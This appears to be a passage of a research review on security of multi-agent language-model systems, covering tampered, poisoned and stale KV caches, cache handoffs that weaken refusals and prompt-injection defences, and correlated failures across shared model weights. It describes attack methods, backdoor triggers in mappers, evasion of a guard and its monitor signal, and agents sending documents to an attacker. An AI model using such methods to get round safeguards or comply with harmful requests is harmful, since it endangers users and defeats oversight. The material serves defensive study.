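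Wang and colleagues had more success with a detector that compares the size of the state at each layer with its size in clean runs. It caught 85% of the PCA attacks on keys and values at the lowest strength and 94% at twice that strength, with false alarms in about 4% of clean runs. But these attacks were not designed to avoid the detector. It also flagged only 4% to 5% of the RePS changes to hidden states inside agents at every strength, which is about its false alarm rate.

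### Signing the state

Detecting tampering is much easier if the receiver doesn't have to judge whether a state looks normal and only checks that nobody has changed it. Brito and Baquero do this with a keyed digest. A digest is a short fingerprint of some data, here computed with a function $H$ called SHA-256. If a single number in the cache changes, the fingerprint comes out completely different. A keyed digest also depends on a secret key $k$, so an attacker without the key cannot make a valid one for an altered cache. The method, known as HMAC, produces a tag

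$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k\big(\text{sender},\, \text{session},\, \text{model},\, H(\text{message}),\, \text{format},\, H(\text{cache})\big).$$

The exchange works as follows:

1. The sender computes a fingerprint of its written message and another of its cache.
2. It puts both into a record with its own identity, the session, the model and the format of the cache.
3. It computes the tag from this record and the key, then sends the message, cache, record and tag.
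4. The receiver computes the fingerprints again from what arrived, compares them with the record, and checks the tag with the key.
5. If anything fails to match, the receiver refuses the cache before using it.

Including the session stops an attacker from resending a genuine cache from an earlier task, and including the message stops them from pairing a genuine cache with different text.

The check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. A correctly programmed HMAC should score perfectly, so these results test the software more than the idea. The earlier attack runs had also saved only descriptions of the caches, so the researchers replayed those instead of the full data. In separate tests on actual cache data, the check caught a change to a single value, scaling, a reversed sign, a wrong session and a wrong key.

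After rejecting a cache, the receiver can either ignore that specialist and use the others' caches, or fall back on the specialist's written statement. On HiddenBench, ignoring the specialist scored 0.338 and using the statement scored 0.185. On the 100 HotPotQA questions, the two options scored about the same, at 0.450 and 0.460. In another test, though, 10 of the team's 21 correct answers each had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. An attacker who cannot forge a cache could therefore still do harm by damaging caches so that the receiver rejects them.

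The digest does not help if the sender itself is compromised. Suppose the attacker has taken over the clinic's scheduling agent. The agent writes "Tuesday at 10", produces a cache that will make the booking agent cancel the appointment, and signs both with its own valid key. The booking agent checks the sender, session, model, message and cache. Everything matches because nothing has changed since the scheduling agent signed it, so the booking agent uses the cache and cancels the appointment. The operator can later find out which agent sent the cache, unless several agents share a key and any of them could have made the tag.

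Because of the same limit, a digest would catch the attacks that Wang and colleagues studied if someone altered the cache between two agents, but not if someone altered it inside the sending agent before that agent signed it.

*KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a pattern that tampering would disturb, for caches that agents pass to one another. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes VeilKV, which encrypts and authenticates stored caches and binds a private cache to its owner and to a number valid for only one request. VeilKV's prototype simulates the secure hardware that would release the keys.

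### Stored caches that carry an attacker's context

An attacker may not need to overwrite anything if a service stores caches and reuses them for other people. The cause is that a passage's keys and values also reflect the text before it. If $C(x \mid p)$ is the cache of passage $x$ computed after text $p$, then in general

$$C(x \mid p_{\text{attacker}}) \neq C(x \mid p_{\text{user}}),$$

even though the passage is the same in both. A service that matches prompts from the first token onwards avoids this problem, because $p$ is then the same too. Systems that reuse a passage's cache wherever it appears do not.

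In *HijackKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited such systems using only an ordinary user's access. The attacker sends a request that places an optimised opening before a passage others are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ. The service stores the passage's cache, which now reflects the opening. When someone else's prompt contains the passage, the service loads this cache, and the opening influences the answer even though none of its words are in the prompt.

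The attack changed the answer in 94% of cases on average across three models of about 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. In about 90% of cases, the model gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. The researchers prepared these attacks using a copy of the target model. When they instead prepared the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and used it against Llama 3.3 70B, about 75% of answers changed, but only about 37% matched the attacker's choice.

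A service can reduce the risk by recomputing part of the stored cache in its new context. Many services already recompute 10% to 20% to preserve accuracy, but this is too little to stop the attack. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 73% of the time when 20% was recomputed and 11.5% of the time when 80% was recomputed. The higher level took about 3.5 times as much computation and would remove most of the time saved by reusing the cache. The attack also works only if the service stores the attacker's version of the passage, which the main experiments assumed. A very popular passage may already have an unaltered entry. Services that compute each document's cache separately, without any preceding text, are less exposed.

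Some systems also store a model's reasoning to help with later questions. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, showed how an ordinary user could abuse this. The attacker gets the model to produce misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking response. The system discards the misleading part and keeps the response with its cache. If the attacker knew the victim's exact question, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and task. When the system instead retrieved stored reasoning for similar questions, the rate was 16% to 46%.

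A widely used text filter flagged only 1% of the stored responses, although each one contained the attacker's intended answer. When Zhu and colleagues recomputed the cache from the same response without the misleading reasoning, the attack worked less well for every model and task, so part of the influence came from text that the system had deleted. They suggest checking all the text that went into a cache before storing it. They tested only one filter, and their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

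Matching from the first token is safe only if two different texts can never match the same cache. Stores usually look up a cache by a short fingerprint of its text, and several popular programs used fast fingerprint functions that were not designed to withstand deliberate attack. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues found different texts with the same fingerprint in about 30 minutes on two processor cores. They used these texts to make a vLLM service use the cache of a malicious system prompt instead of the genuine one, for less than a dollar per attack.

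They also attacked semantic caches, which store answers and return them when a new question is similar enough. In their tests on GPTCache, 75% of the targeted lookups returned a poisoned answer. These caches hold text, so an operator can at least inspect the answers. The developers of vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix have fixed the flaws with measures such as stronger fingerprint functions.

Even a strong fingerprint protects only the information used to compute it. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) found that three add-ons for sharing caches between vLLM servers all computed the fingerprint from the prompt's tokens alone. Two requests with the same text could therefore share a cache even if they used different versions of a model or the operator had not allowed them to share. The digest that Brito and Baquero propose would detect a cache from the wrong model version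 if each version has its own identity in the record.

Damage to a stored cache is also hard to detect from the answers. Many requests may read one physical copy of a shared system prompt's cache, so a single flipped bit can affect all of them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped individual bits in such a copy while vLLM served Qwen3-8B. About 60% of the changed responses to trivia questions went from right to wrong, compared with about 2% on programming tasks. The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), found that flips in 13 of 16 bit positions still produced coherent text. Both studies therefore recommend checking the stored data. A simple checksum is enough to detect accidental damage, but an attacker who can rewrite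 the cache may be able to rewrite the checksum too, unless it depends on a secret key.

### Content that survives a rollback

Agents often try a step, reject it and go back. The application then deletes the rejected step from its transcript, but if it keeps the session's KV cache to save time, the model continues from a state that still contains the deleted text. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of this in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. Their agent first read material naming a recipient chosen by an attacker. The application rejected and deleted that material, and the agent then had to send a sensitive document to a different recipient, an approved finance desk.

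The researchers tested seven models of 3.8 to 36 billion parameters in nine variants each. In 25 of the 63 cases, the agent sent the document to the attacker's recipient. It never did so when they rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript. Two models failed in all nine variants and three in none, with no clear relation to size. The agent also failed in 7 of 21 cases where the deleted text named the recipient but contained no instruction.

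In every case, the old cache had the same effect as leaving the deleted text in the prompt. The cache did not make the attack more persuasive, but it hid the cause from anyone reading the transcript. The built-in rollback function of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, did not help because it restores the transcript but does not guarantee the state of the cache. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced failures from 25 to 14 in the 45 cases where the researchers tried it.

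An application can avoid the problem by rebuilding the session's cache, cutting it back to the last accepted step, or restoring a copy saved at that point. All three removed every failure in the cases tested, and they leave other users' caches intact. Zhang and Yang estimate that on a server with 64 users, repairing one session would take about 0.1 seconds of processing, compared with 6.5 seconds to rebuild everyone's cache. vLLM's ordinary prefix cache does not have this flaw, because it loads only entries that match text in the current request. The applications at risk are those that keep a session's cache themselves.

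## Safety training when one model continues from another's state

An unaltered cache with a valid signature can still make the receiving model less safe. Safety training teaches a model how to respond to text it processes itself, but a model that continues from a different model's cache does not process the original text. In the coding assistant described earlier, the hardened main agent writes its fix from a cheaper subagent's cache of a web page, including any instruction an attacker planted there.

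Let $T$ be the target model, $S$ the source model, $M$ the mapper, and $\mathcal{C}_T(x)$ the cache that $T$ computes from a prompt $x$. The target normally draws its answer $y$ from the first distribution below, but after a handoff it draws from the second.

$$p_T\big(y \mid \mathcal{C}_T(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_T\big(y \mid M(\mathcal{C}_S(x))\big)$$

The target's weights, which hold its safety training, normally produce both the cache and the answer. After a handoff, most of the cache comes from another model, so the target's weights produce little more than the answer. How much safety is lost depends on how much of the training takes effect through the cache.

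### How much of a refusal sits in the cache

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, studied this by swapping caches between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained a separate copy for each of 12 behaviours, such as refusing every request, even harmless ones. The original model mostly refused too when it continued from the refusing copy's cache, and that copy mostly stopped refusing when it continued from the original model's cache.

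Skills depended much less on the cache. For instance, a copy trained to convert Hungarian spelling into pronunciation kept most of its ability when it used the original model's cache. A handoff could therefore leave a model competent but less cautious, and an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

Much of the effect came from a few positions in the prompt, especially the system prompt and the markers that separate it from the user's message and the answer. These tokens are identical in every training example, so Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to store its new behaviour at those positions. Their copies had only light training, though, and refusing everything is simpler than telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The copies relied less on their own caches when the learning rate was higher or when training changed all the weights. A developer's full safety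 training may therefore keep more of its effect when a model uses another model's cache than the copies' training did.

Work on cache compression also suggests that caches contain information relevant to safety. To save memory, some systems discard the cache entries that seem least important. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes a method that uses a direction in the keys to identify entries that matter for refusals, and favours keeping them. With one compression method, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 68% to 13% and lowered the average score on a long-text benchmark by about one point.

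A cache can also carry over how the source model would respond. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a model with no instruction training, to look up a value in a list and return only that value. With its own cache, it usually repeated the question and scored 0%. With a cache from the instruction-trained version, it scored 91% on prompts of about 2,000 tokens, although its weights had not changed. If instructions to be brief can pass between models this way, a decision to comply with a harmful request might too.

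### Handoffs with no attacker

In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, published in November 2026, Baser and colleagues tested how well safety training survives a mapped handoff. They used three pairs of models: Qwen3 14B to 32B, Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, and Ministral 3 8B to 14B. They tested four types of mapper on each pair and fitted each mapper once on educational web text and once on chat conversations, for 24 settings in total.

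The four types are the linear mapper that Heo and colleagues developed, their variant with a small neural network, the SwaT mapper from *Swarm Telepathy*, and CacheBridge. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed CacheBridge to be fast in a real server. It computes each part of the target's cache from only one matching part of each source layer it uses, so it takes up an eighth to a twelfth as much memory as the linear mapper. In their tests, a complete handoff with the linear mapper took about 2.8 times as long as a fresh prefill at 8,000 tokens. CacheBridge took about a sixth as long as a fresh prefill at 32,000 tokens. Like the other mappers, it is meant to preserve the quality of ordinary answers, and its fitting procedure does not reward preserving refusals.

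Baser and colleagues ran the target on 240 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, both with and without a handoff. They used the same settings, so the two runs for each request differed only in which model had computed the cache. A classifier judged whether each answer complied with the request, and a second model that judged all the answers agreed with the classifier 91% of the time.

With no attacker and an ordinary, safety-trained source, harmful compliance rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings. If handoffs had no effect, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance. The table shows the range of changes across the eight mappers for each pair, in percentage points, and the results when an attacker controlled the source.

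| Target | Complies when it reads the request itself | Change with ordinary source | Change with untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 | +33.3 to +42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 | +16.3 to +40.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 | +23.8 to +45.4 |

The largest increase in compliance without an attacker was Ministral's, from 25.0% to 49.6%. In 7 of the 13 settings, compliance after the handoff was also significantly higher than the source's own rate, so the combination was less safe than either model alone. The target picking up a smaller model's weaker refusals would not by itself explain these cases.

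General damage to the target does not explain the results either. Every mapper reduced the target's accuracy, but the mappers that reduced arithmetic accuracy the most tended to raise compliance less. A badly damaged model may be less able to give a harmful answer that the classifier would count.

With Llama, four of the eight mappers made the target significantly safer, by up to 15.8 points. With these mappers, the target refused 4.8% to 7.2% of safe but sensitive-sounding prompts, compared with 6.8% normally, so it was not simply refusing more of everything. Only two of the four improvements remained when the model chose its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. An operator therefore can't assume that a handoff will shift refusals in a particular direction, and has to test the exact pair of models and mapper.

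### What attackers gain

The simplest attacker sends text and knows nothing about the models. Baser and colleagues tried ten published jailbreak templates, which wrap a harmful request in a role-play or an unusual format, and compared each with the same template sent directly to the target. In 21 of the 24 settings, at least one template worked significantly better after the handoff. With the linear mapper fitted on web text, role-play made Qwen3 32B comply with 54.7% of requests, compared with 26.4% when sent directly. The largest increase was 69.2 percentage points, with Llama.

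An attacker may also be able to make a service switch models repeatedly, for example through a model-selection menu. Mapping the cache back and forth up to six times raised compliance significantly in 16 settings, by up to 38.8 points. Repeated handoffs also reduce accuracy, as noted earlier, but in some chains refusals declined sooner than accuracy did. In a Qwen chain with a mapper fitted on chat, compliance rose from about 21% to between 36% and 39% after two to five switches, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed between 66% and 74%. The models generated no text between switches in these tests. In a real conversation, each model would usually write something before the next switch, and that text might restore some of its tendency to refuse or add to the drift.

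Compliance rose most consistently when the attacker controlled the source model. An attacker could gain this control if a developer downloads a tampered model, or if another company runs the agent that reads the prompt. The researchers tested this with public copies of the source models that had been modified to remove refusals. These copies work with the existing mappers because their architecture is unchanged. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, compliance rose in all 24 settings, by 16.3 to 45.4 percentage points. On StrongREJECT, a second set of harmful requests, the targets normally complied with 0.3% to 2.2% of requests, and the untrusted source added 16.0 to 64.9 percentage points.

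Someone who controls such a source could ask it for harmful answers directly, so they would use a handoff to get answers from a more capable model. One altered copy of Qwen3 14B answered 187 HarmBench requests that Qwen3 32B refused when it read them itself. After a handoff from that copy, Qwen3 32B answered 123 of them. With the altered source, it also scored 69.4% on MMLU and 76.8% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, about the same as with an unaltered one, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal that the source had been swapped.

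Handoffs in other directions were no safer. An untrusted source raised compliance by 20.8 to 59.2 points in all 24 settings where the larger model read and the smaller one answered. Only SwaT can translate caches between model families, and it raised compliance without an attacker in four of six cases, by up to 32.9 points.

In 10 of 12 comparisons, mappers fitted on chat data produced larger gains for jailbreak templates and for switching than mappers fitted on web text. The reason is unclear, although giving the mapper more source layers had much less effect. A company building a chat product would probably choose chat data, so results for mappers fitted on web text may understate its risk. When the source was untrusted, chat data made things worse in only about half of the comparisons.

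An attacker with the weights of both models and the mapper can also search across the whole handoff for text that makes the target comply with harmful requests. With one type of mapper, this worked on at least 90% of 40 harmful requests for every target, compared with at most 65% for a similar search against a target on its own. Someone who supplies a mapper or its fitting data can build in a backdoor that removes refusals only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. With two types of mapper, the backdoor raised compliance to between 46.7% and 77.1%, compared with between 10.0% and 38.3% for clean mappers. Ordinary quality checks miss the backdoor because their prompts lack the trigger.

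### A hardened agent that never reads the page

The coding assistant's main agent has a defence against prompt injection as well as ordinary safety training. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the strongest defences of this kind. It adds a separate slot to the chat format for untrusted data, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The model is then trained on examples where this data contains an unrelated instruction, which makes it more likely to answer the user's request and less likely to follow the planted instruction.

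An earlier version of the method put nearly all the planted instructions at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it came from the user. Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use, from 15.5% to 84.5%. The finished model followed 0.5% of the injections in one benchmark, compared with 95.7% before the training, and lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight tests of usefulness.

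This training assumes that the model itself reads the untrusted data in its labelled slot. Baser and colleagues removed that condition by having a Llama model with 3 billion parameters read the user's task and the untrusted data. Meta-SecAlign-8B, a hardened version of Llama 3.1 8B, then answered from the mapped cache. They took 208 tasks from the AlpacaFarm benchmark and planted a harmless instruction to print one word, in eight variants. They also used 3,000 items from TaskTracker, where the planted tasks include coding requests and harmful questions. The table shows how often the answering model carried out the planted task.

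| Who reads the data and who answers | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened 8B model does both | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 3B model reads, hardened 8B answers, mapper fitted on web text | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| 3B model reads, hardened 8B answers, mapper fitted on chat | 1.9–44.2% | 10.6–20.1% |
| Ordinary 8B model reads, hardened 8B answers, no mapper | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary 8B model does both | 34.7% | 24.8% |

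The handoff removed most of the protection. In the setting where the rate was 1.9%, an apparent exception, the target refused the whole task for 46% to 69% of the prompts in one class of attack, so the user would often have received no answer.

The defence mostly fails even without a mapper, so mapper errors are not the main cause. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so it can use that model's cache directly, without translation. When it did, it still followed 31.9% of the AlpacaFarm injections, only 2.8 points fewer than the ordinary model, which lacks the defence. Its general ability was intact, at 65.0% on MMLU compared with 63.8% normally. The defence must therefore act mainly while the model processes the prompt, which fits the results of Loos and Eberle's cache swaps. The mapper still has some influence, since results vary widely between mappers. Translation errors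 may also matter more for jailbreaks, which were not tested without a mapper.

For the same reason, a better mapper would probably not restore the defence. If the subagent has processed the planted text as an instruction, an accurate translation would preserve that. Baser and colleagues suggest two untested variations, but expect neither to be enough. An operator could fit the mapper on the hardened model, with examples that use the slot for untrusted data. Alternatively, the main agent could read the user's instructions itself and receive only the web page as a cache, although no published mapper can attach a translated passage to a cache the target already has.

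The more direct remedies are to harden the subagent, since it reads the page, or to have the main agent read the page again. Rereading the page would give up the saving that motivated the handoff. The experiments did not include a hardened subagent, and a small model may be more difficult to harden without making it less capable.

The AlpacaFarm test, which checks whether the model prints a word, shows that the defence no longer separates instructions from data. It does not measure how often an agent with real tools would take a damaging action, such as leaking a password. Ordinary safety training or limits on what the agent's tools can do might still stop some requests.

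### Reuse between versions of one model

Developers already propose a kind of reuse that resembles the test without a mapper. Many companies run several fine-tuned versions of one model, each specialised for a task, and these versions can often use one another's caches. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues present a system for this kind of sharing. *ICaRus* designs the versions to share an identical cache by freezing the part of the model that computes the cache and fine-tuning only the part that generates answers. Meta-SecAlign seems to work mostly while the model reads its input, so a defence like it would be hard to add to just one version in that design.

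*To Cache or Not to Cache*, an October 2026 study by Lin, Liu, Liu and Wang, examined how safety changes when versions of one base model use each other's caches directly. It involved no attacker and no mapper between models of different sizes. Baser and colleagues call it the work closest to theirs and report that it measured shifts in safety from this reuse. Loos and Eberle cite it for the finding that running a fine-tuned model on its base model's cache can remove safety behaviour the developer intended.

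Reusing a cache can also remove harmful behaviour. Loos and Eberle trained some of their copies on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which made them give misaligned answers more generally. This behaviour mostly disappeared when the copies used the original model's cache. The behaviour can also transfer to the original model. The original Qwen2.5 7B never gave misaligned answers on its own, but it did so 4.8% of the time when it used the cache of the copy trained on bad medical advice, including the cache entries for the answer itself. That copy gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. Whether sharing makes a system safer therefore depends on which version had the better training and which one reads the other's cache.

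A model may also continue from an older version's state after an update. The service may have stored the old version's caches for long system prompts or popular documents, and recomputing them all costs money. Tao and colleagues tested reusing old caches after four updates, in models with 30 billion to 750 billion parameters. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the new version of a 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 0.5% of the answers it got right with its own cache. The new version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 78%. Even where old caches preserved correct answers, they could change what else the model wrote and when it stopped.

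Tao and colleagues' results show that reused caches can change the behaviour of models far larger than the 3 to 32 billion parameter models that Baser and colleagues tested. However, they measured retrieval, question answering and speed, not refusals, so their results do not show whether handoffs weaken safety in such large models. If refusals depend on the cache in large models too, an update that a company releases to fix a safety problem might work less well on prompts it cached before the update.

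Quality tests can miss a loss of refusals even when a model uses only its own cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied quantization, which saves memory by storing each number in the cache with fewer bits. In Mistral 7B, quantization removed 15.2% of refusals, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. They found no number of bits that was safe for all eleven models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

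### Repairing the cache before the target uses it

Baser and colleagues tested three defences that leave the target model unchanged. The simplest adds examples of refusals to the text used to fit the mapper. They refitted the linear Qwen mapper with 500 conversations in which a harmful request was refused. With an untrusted source, the target's compliance with harmful requests fell from 51.6% to about 32%, and the mapper's handling of ordinary text hardly changed. Compliance was still above the 20.5% measured when the target read the same requests itself. The examples can't remove the whole effect because the mapper still translates whatever the source has computed, and this source's state already represented a decision to comply.

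VReparo, the defence proposed in *To Cache or Not to Cache*, corrects the values in the cache after they arrive. For each part of each layer, it learns a linear adjustment that moves the reused values closer to those the target would have computed. This works well when the source is honest. In the Qwen setting where role-play had raised compliance from 26.4% to 54.7%, VReparo brought it back to 27.7%. With an untrusted source, compliance still ranged from 26.7% to 56.2% with Qwen and reached up to 58.8% with Llama. In one Llama setting, the correction also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 42.8% to 5.6%. VReparo was designed for reuse between versions of one model and without attackers in mind, so these tests go well beyond its original purpose.

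HandoffGuard, which Baser and colleagues designed themselves, learns its correction with an attacker present. It sits on the receiving side and adjusts the key $k$ and value $v$ of nearly every mapped token at each layer:

$$[k;v] \leftarrow [k;v] + r\,U\,\mathrm{GELU}\big(D\,[k/\lVert k\rVert;\; v/\lVert v\rVert]\big).$$

The matrix $D$ compresses the key and value to 64 numbers, GELU is a standard nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the result back to full size. The factor $r$ scales the correction to the size of the token's entries. $U$ starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. For Ministral, the guard has about 10 million parameters, compared with about a billion for the mapper. With long prompts, the guard adds 3.6% to 8.2% of the time the target's own prefill would have taken.

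The training aims to make the target answer as it would have if it had read the prompt itself. The researchers first record the target's normal reply $y^*$ to each prompt. They then adjust the guard $G$ to minimise

$$\sum_{t \le 32} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_T\big(\cdot \mid G(M(\mathcal{C}_{S'}(x))), y^*_{<t}\big)\Big),$$

where KL measures how far the target's predictions from the guarded cache differ from its normal predictions, over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The source $S'$ is sometimes the ordinary model and sometimes a copy without refusals. Because the guard learns to reproduce normal replies, it has no reason to refuse a harmless request that the target would answer. A stricter version also trains against small disturbances that push the source towards compliance.

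The table shows how often each target complied with HarmBench requests when the source was untrusted. In the last column, the attacker knew the guard's weights and trained the source to evade the guard.

| Target | Reads the request itself | No guard | Standard guard | Stricter guard | Stricter guard, attacker knows its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 73.3% |
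| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 75.0% |

The standard guard brought every target's rate to at most 4.5 points above normal. Compared with unguarded handoffs, it lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points and improved arithmetic. The stricter guard is less practical because, with Llama, it rejected 87.4% of harmless requests phrased as role-play.

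These results come from the same altered source that the guard was trained against, so they don't show how well it would work against a different one. Changing the mapper made the stricter guard less effective in one case. When Qwen used CacheBridge instead of the linear mapper, the guard reduced compliance only from 55.0% to 33.8%, and Baser and colleagues had to retrain it to reach 19.6%. Both guards also made one group of jailbreak templates more effective against Llama, raising compliance from the normal 29.6% to between 45% and 62%.

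HandoffGuard mostly replaces successful prompt injections with refusals. The standard guard lowered the hardened Llama model's injection rate from 29.6% to 10.0%. The stricter guard lowered it to zero by making the model refuse 94% of the tasks that contained an injection. It also made the model refuse 18% of clean tasks. In the coding assistant, the planted instruction would fail, but the user's bug would not get fixed. An attacker who only wants to stop the work could plant an instruction to trigger a refusal.

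The attacker in the last column needs the guard's weights. The same fine-tuning without the guard reached only 12.1% with Qwen and 9.2% with Llama once the stricter guard was in place. To see how the informed attack worked, the researchers measured an internal signal that is normally high when the target reads a harmful request. An ordinary untrusted source lowers this signal, and the guard restores it. The informed attacker left the signal high but made the target begin its answer with words of agreement, and the target then kept complying. A monitor that watches only this signal would therefore miss the attack.

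Baser and colleagues conclude that an operator should keep the guard's weights private and still authenticate every source. But authentication would not help a developer who unknowingly downloaded a tampered model and registered it as the genuine source, so the operator also needs to test whether the source itself refuses harmful requests before trusting its caches.

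## Shared weights and updates put one weakness in every agent

A flaw in a model's weights can affect every agent that runs on them, whereas an altered cache affects only the tasks that use it. Agents share weights when they run copies of one base model, load the same add-on, or pool what each has learned into a common update.

The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained numbers that adjusts a model while its original weights stay fixed. The agent replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

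$$W = W_0 + AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (the width of $A$) holds 65,536. A company can therefore give each agent its own adapter cheaply, or install one adapter in all of them.

*LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) studied teams in which a planner, a tool user and a reviewer run on one model with different adapters. When two of these agents read the same text, the values in their caches had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Agents with different roles can thus have very similar internal representations, and they probably share many of the base model's weaknesses.

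### How a common flaw defeats a vote

When many agents fail together because they share one flaw, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose five agents vote on whether to approve a payment, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three agents are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k} \approx 0.0086,$$

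or 0.86% of the time.

Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each agent's error probability $p$ comes from a flaw they all have. With probability $\beta p$, the flaw makes all five wrong at once. Otherwise, each agent errs independently with probability $q = (1-\beta)p/(1-\beta p)$, which keeps its overall error rate at $p$. The vote then fails with probability

$$P = \beta p + (1-\beta p)\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}.$$

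If half of the error probability is common ($\beta = 0.5$), the vote fails about 5.1% of the time. The common flaw accounts for 5 percentage points of that, and adding voters reduces only the remaining 0.1, so a vote among 1,000 such agents would still fail 5% of the time. If all of the error probability is common, the vote fails 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

The formula assumes that the common flaw affects either every agent or none, and that all other errors are independent. Real flaws may affect only some agents.

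### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement would probably arise even between models with nothing in common.

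Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. This weakens checks in which one model grades another, because the grader marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one.

Later studies also found high correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of different models had a correlation of 0.77. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the statistic, among 15 small models estimating quantities. In that study, models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families, so buying from several companies may add less independence than expected.

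Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, convert such correlations into an effective number of independent agents. If every pair among $N$ agents has error correlation $\rho$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Copies of Llama 3.1 8B that bet on the answers to factual questions had a correlation ($\rho$) of about 0.70, so ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent agents. As the number of copies $N$ grows, the effective number of independent agents $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so 1,000 copies would also count as about 1.4. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy.

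Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Under the same common-flaw assumption, these correlations would give the five-agent vote failure rates of about 7% and 4%. Mixing models would lower the failure rate, but the vote would still fail about five times as often as it would with independent errors.

Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people or a scoring model rate highly. In the Tulu 3 models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. The study's questions target common misconceptions, which may inflate these figures.

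Researchers also disagree on how to tell whether models make the same mistakes because they share a flaw or because the questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on which models researchers compare. When they compare only similar models, the shared mistakes make the questions look hard, and the models seem independent.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model when the models differ in ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these shared errors. Giving the weaker models as many votes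 as the best one probably lowered it too.

### Attacks that work on many models

These studies measure mistakes on test questions, but an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models, most of them from 2025. The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models.

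An attack that worked once did not always work again on the same model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked again in at least half of the replays. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who sent one such attack to 1,000 copies of a model doing the same task would compromise about 500 of them.

Attacks that broke a more robust model were more likely to work on others. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. The attacks that broke Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus but worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. A mixed population therefore resists many weak attacks, but an attack that defeats its strongest model will probably defeat many of the rest. Participants could reuse a successful attack on other models during the competition, so these rates may overstate how well attacks transfer.

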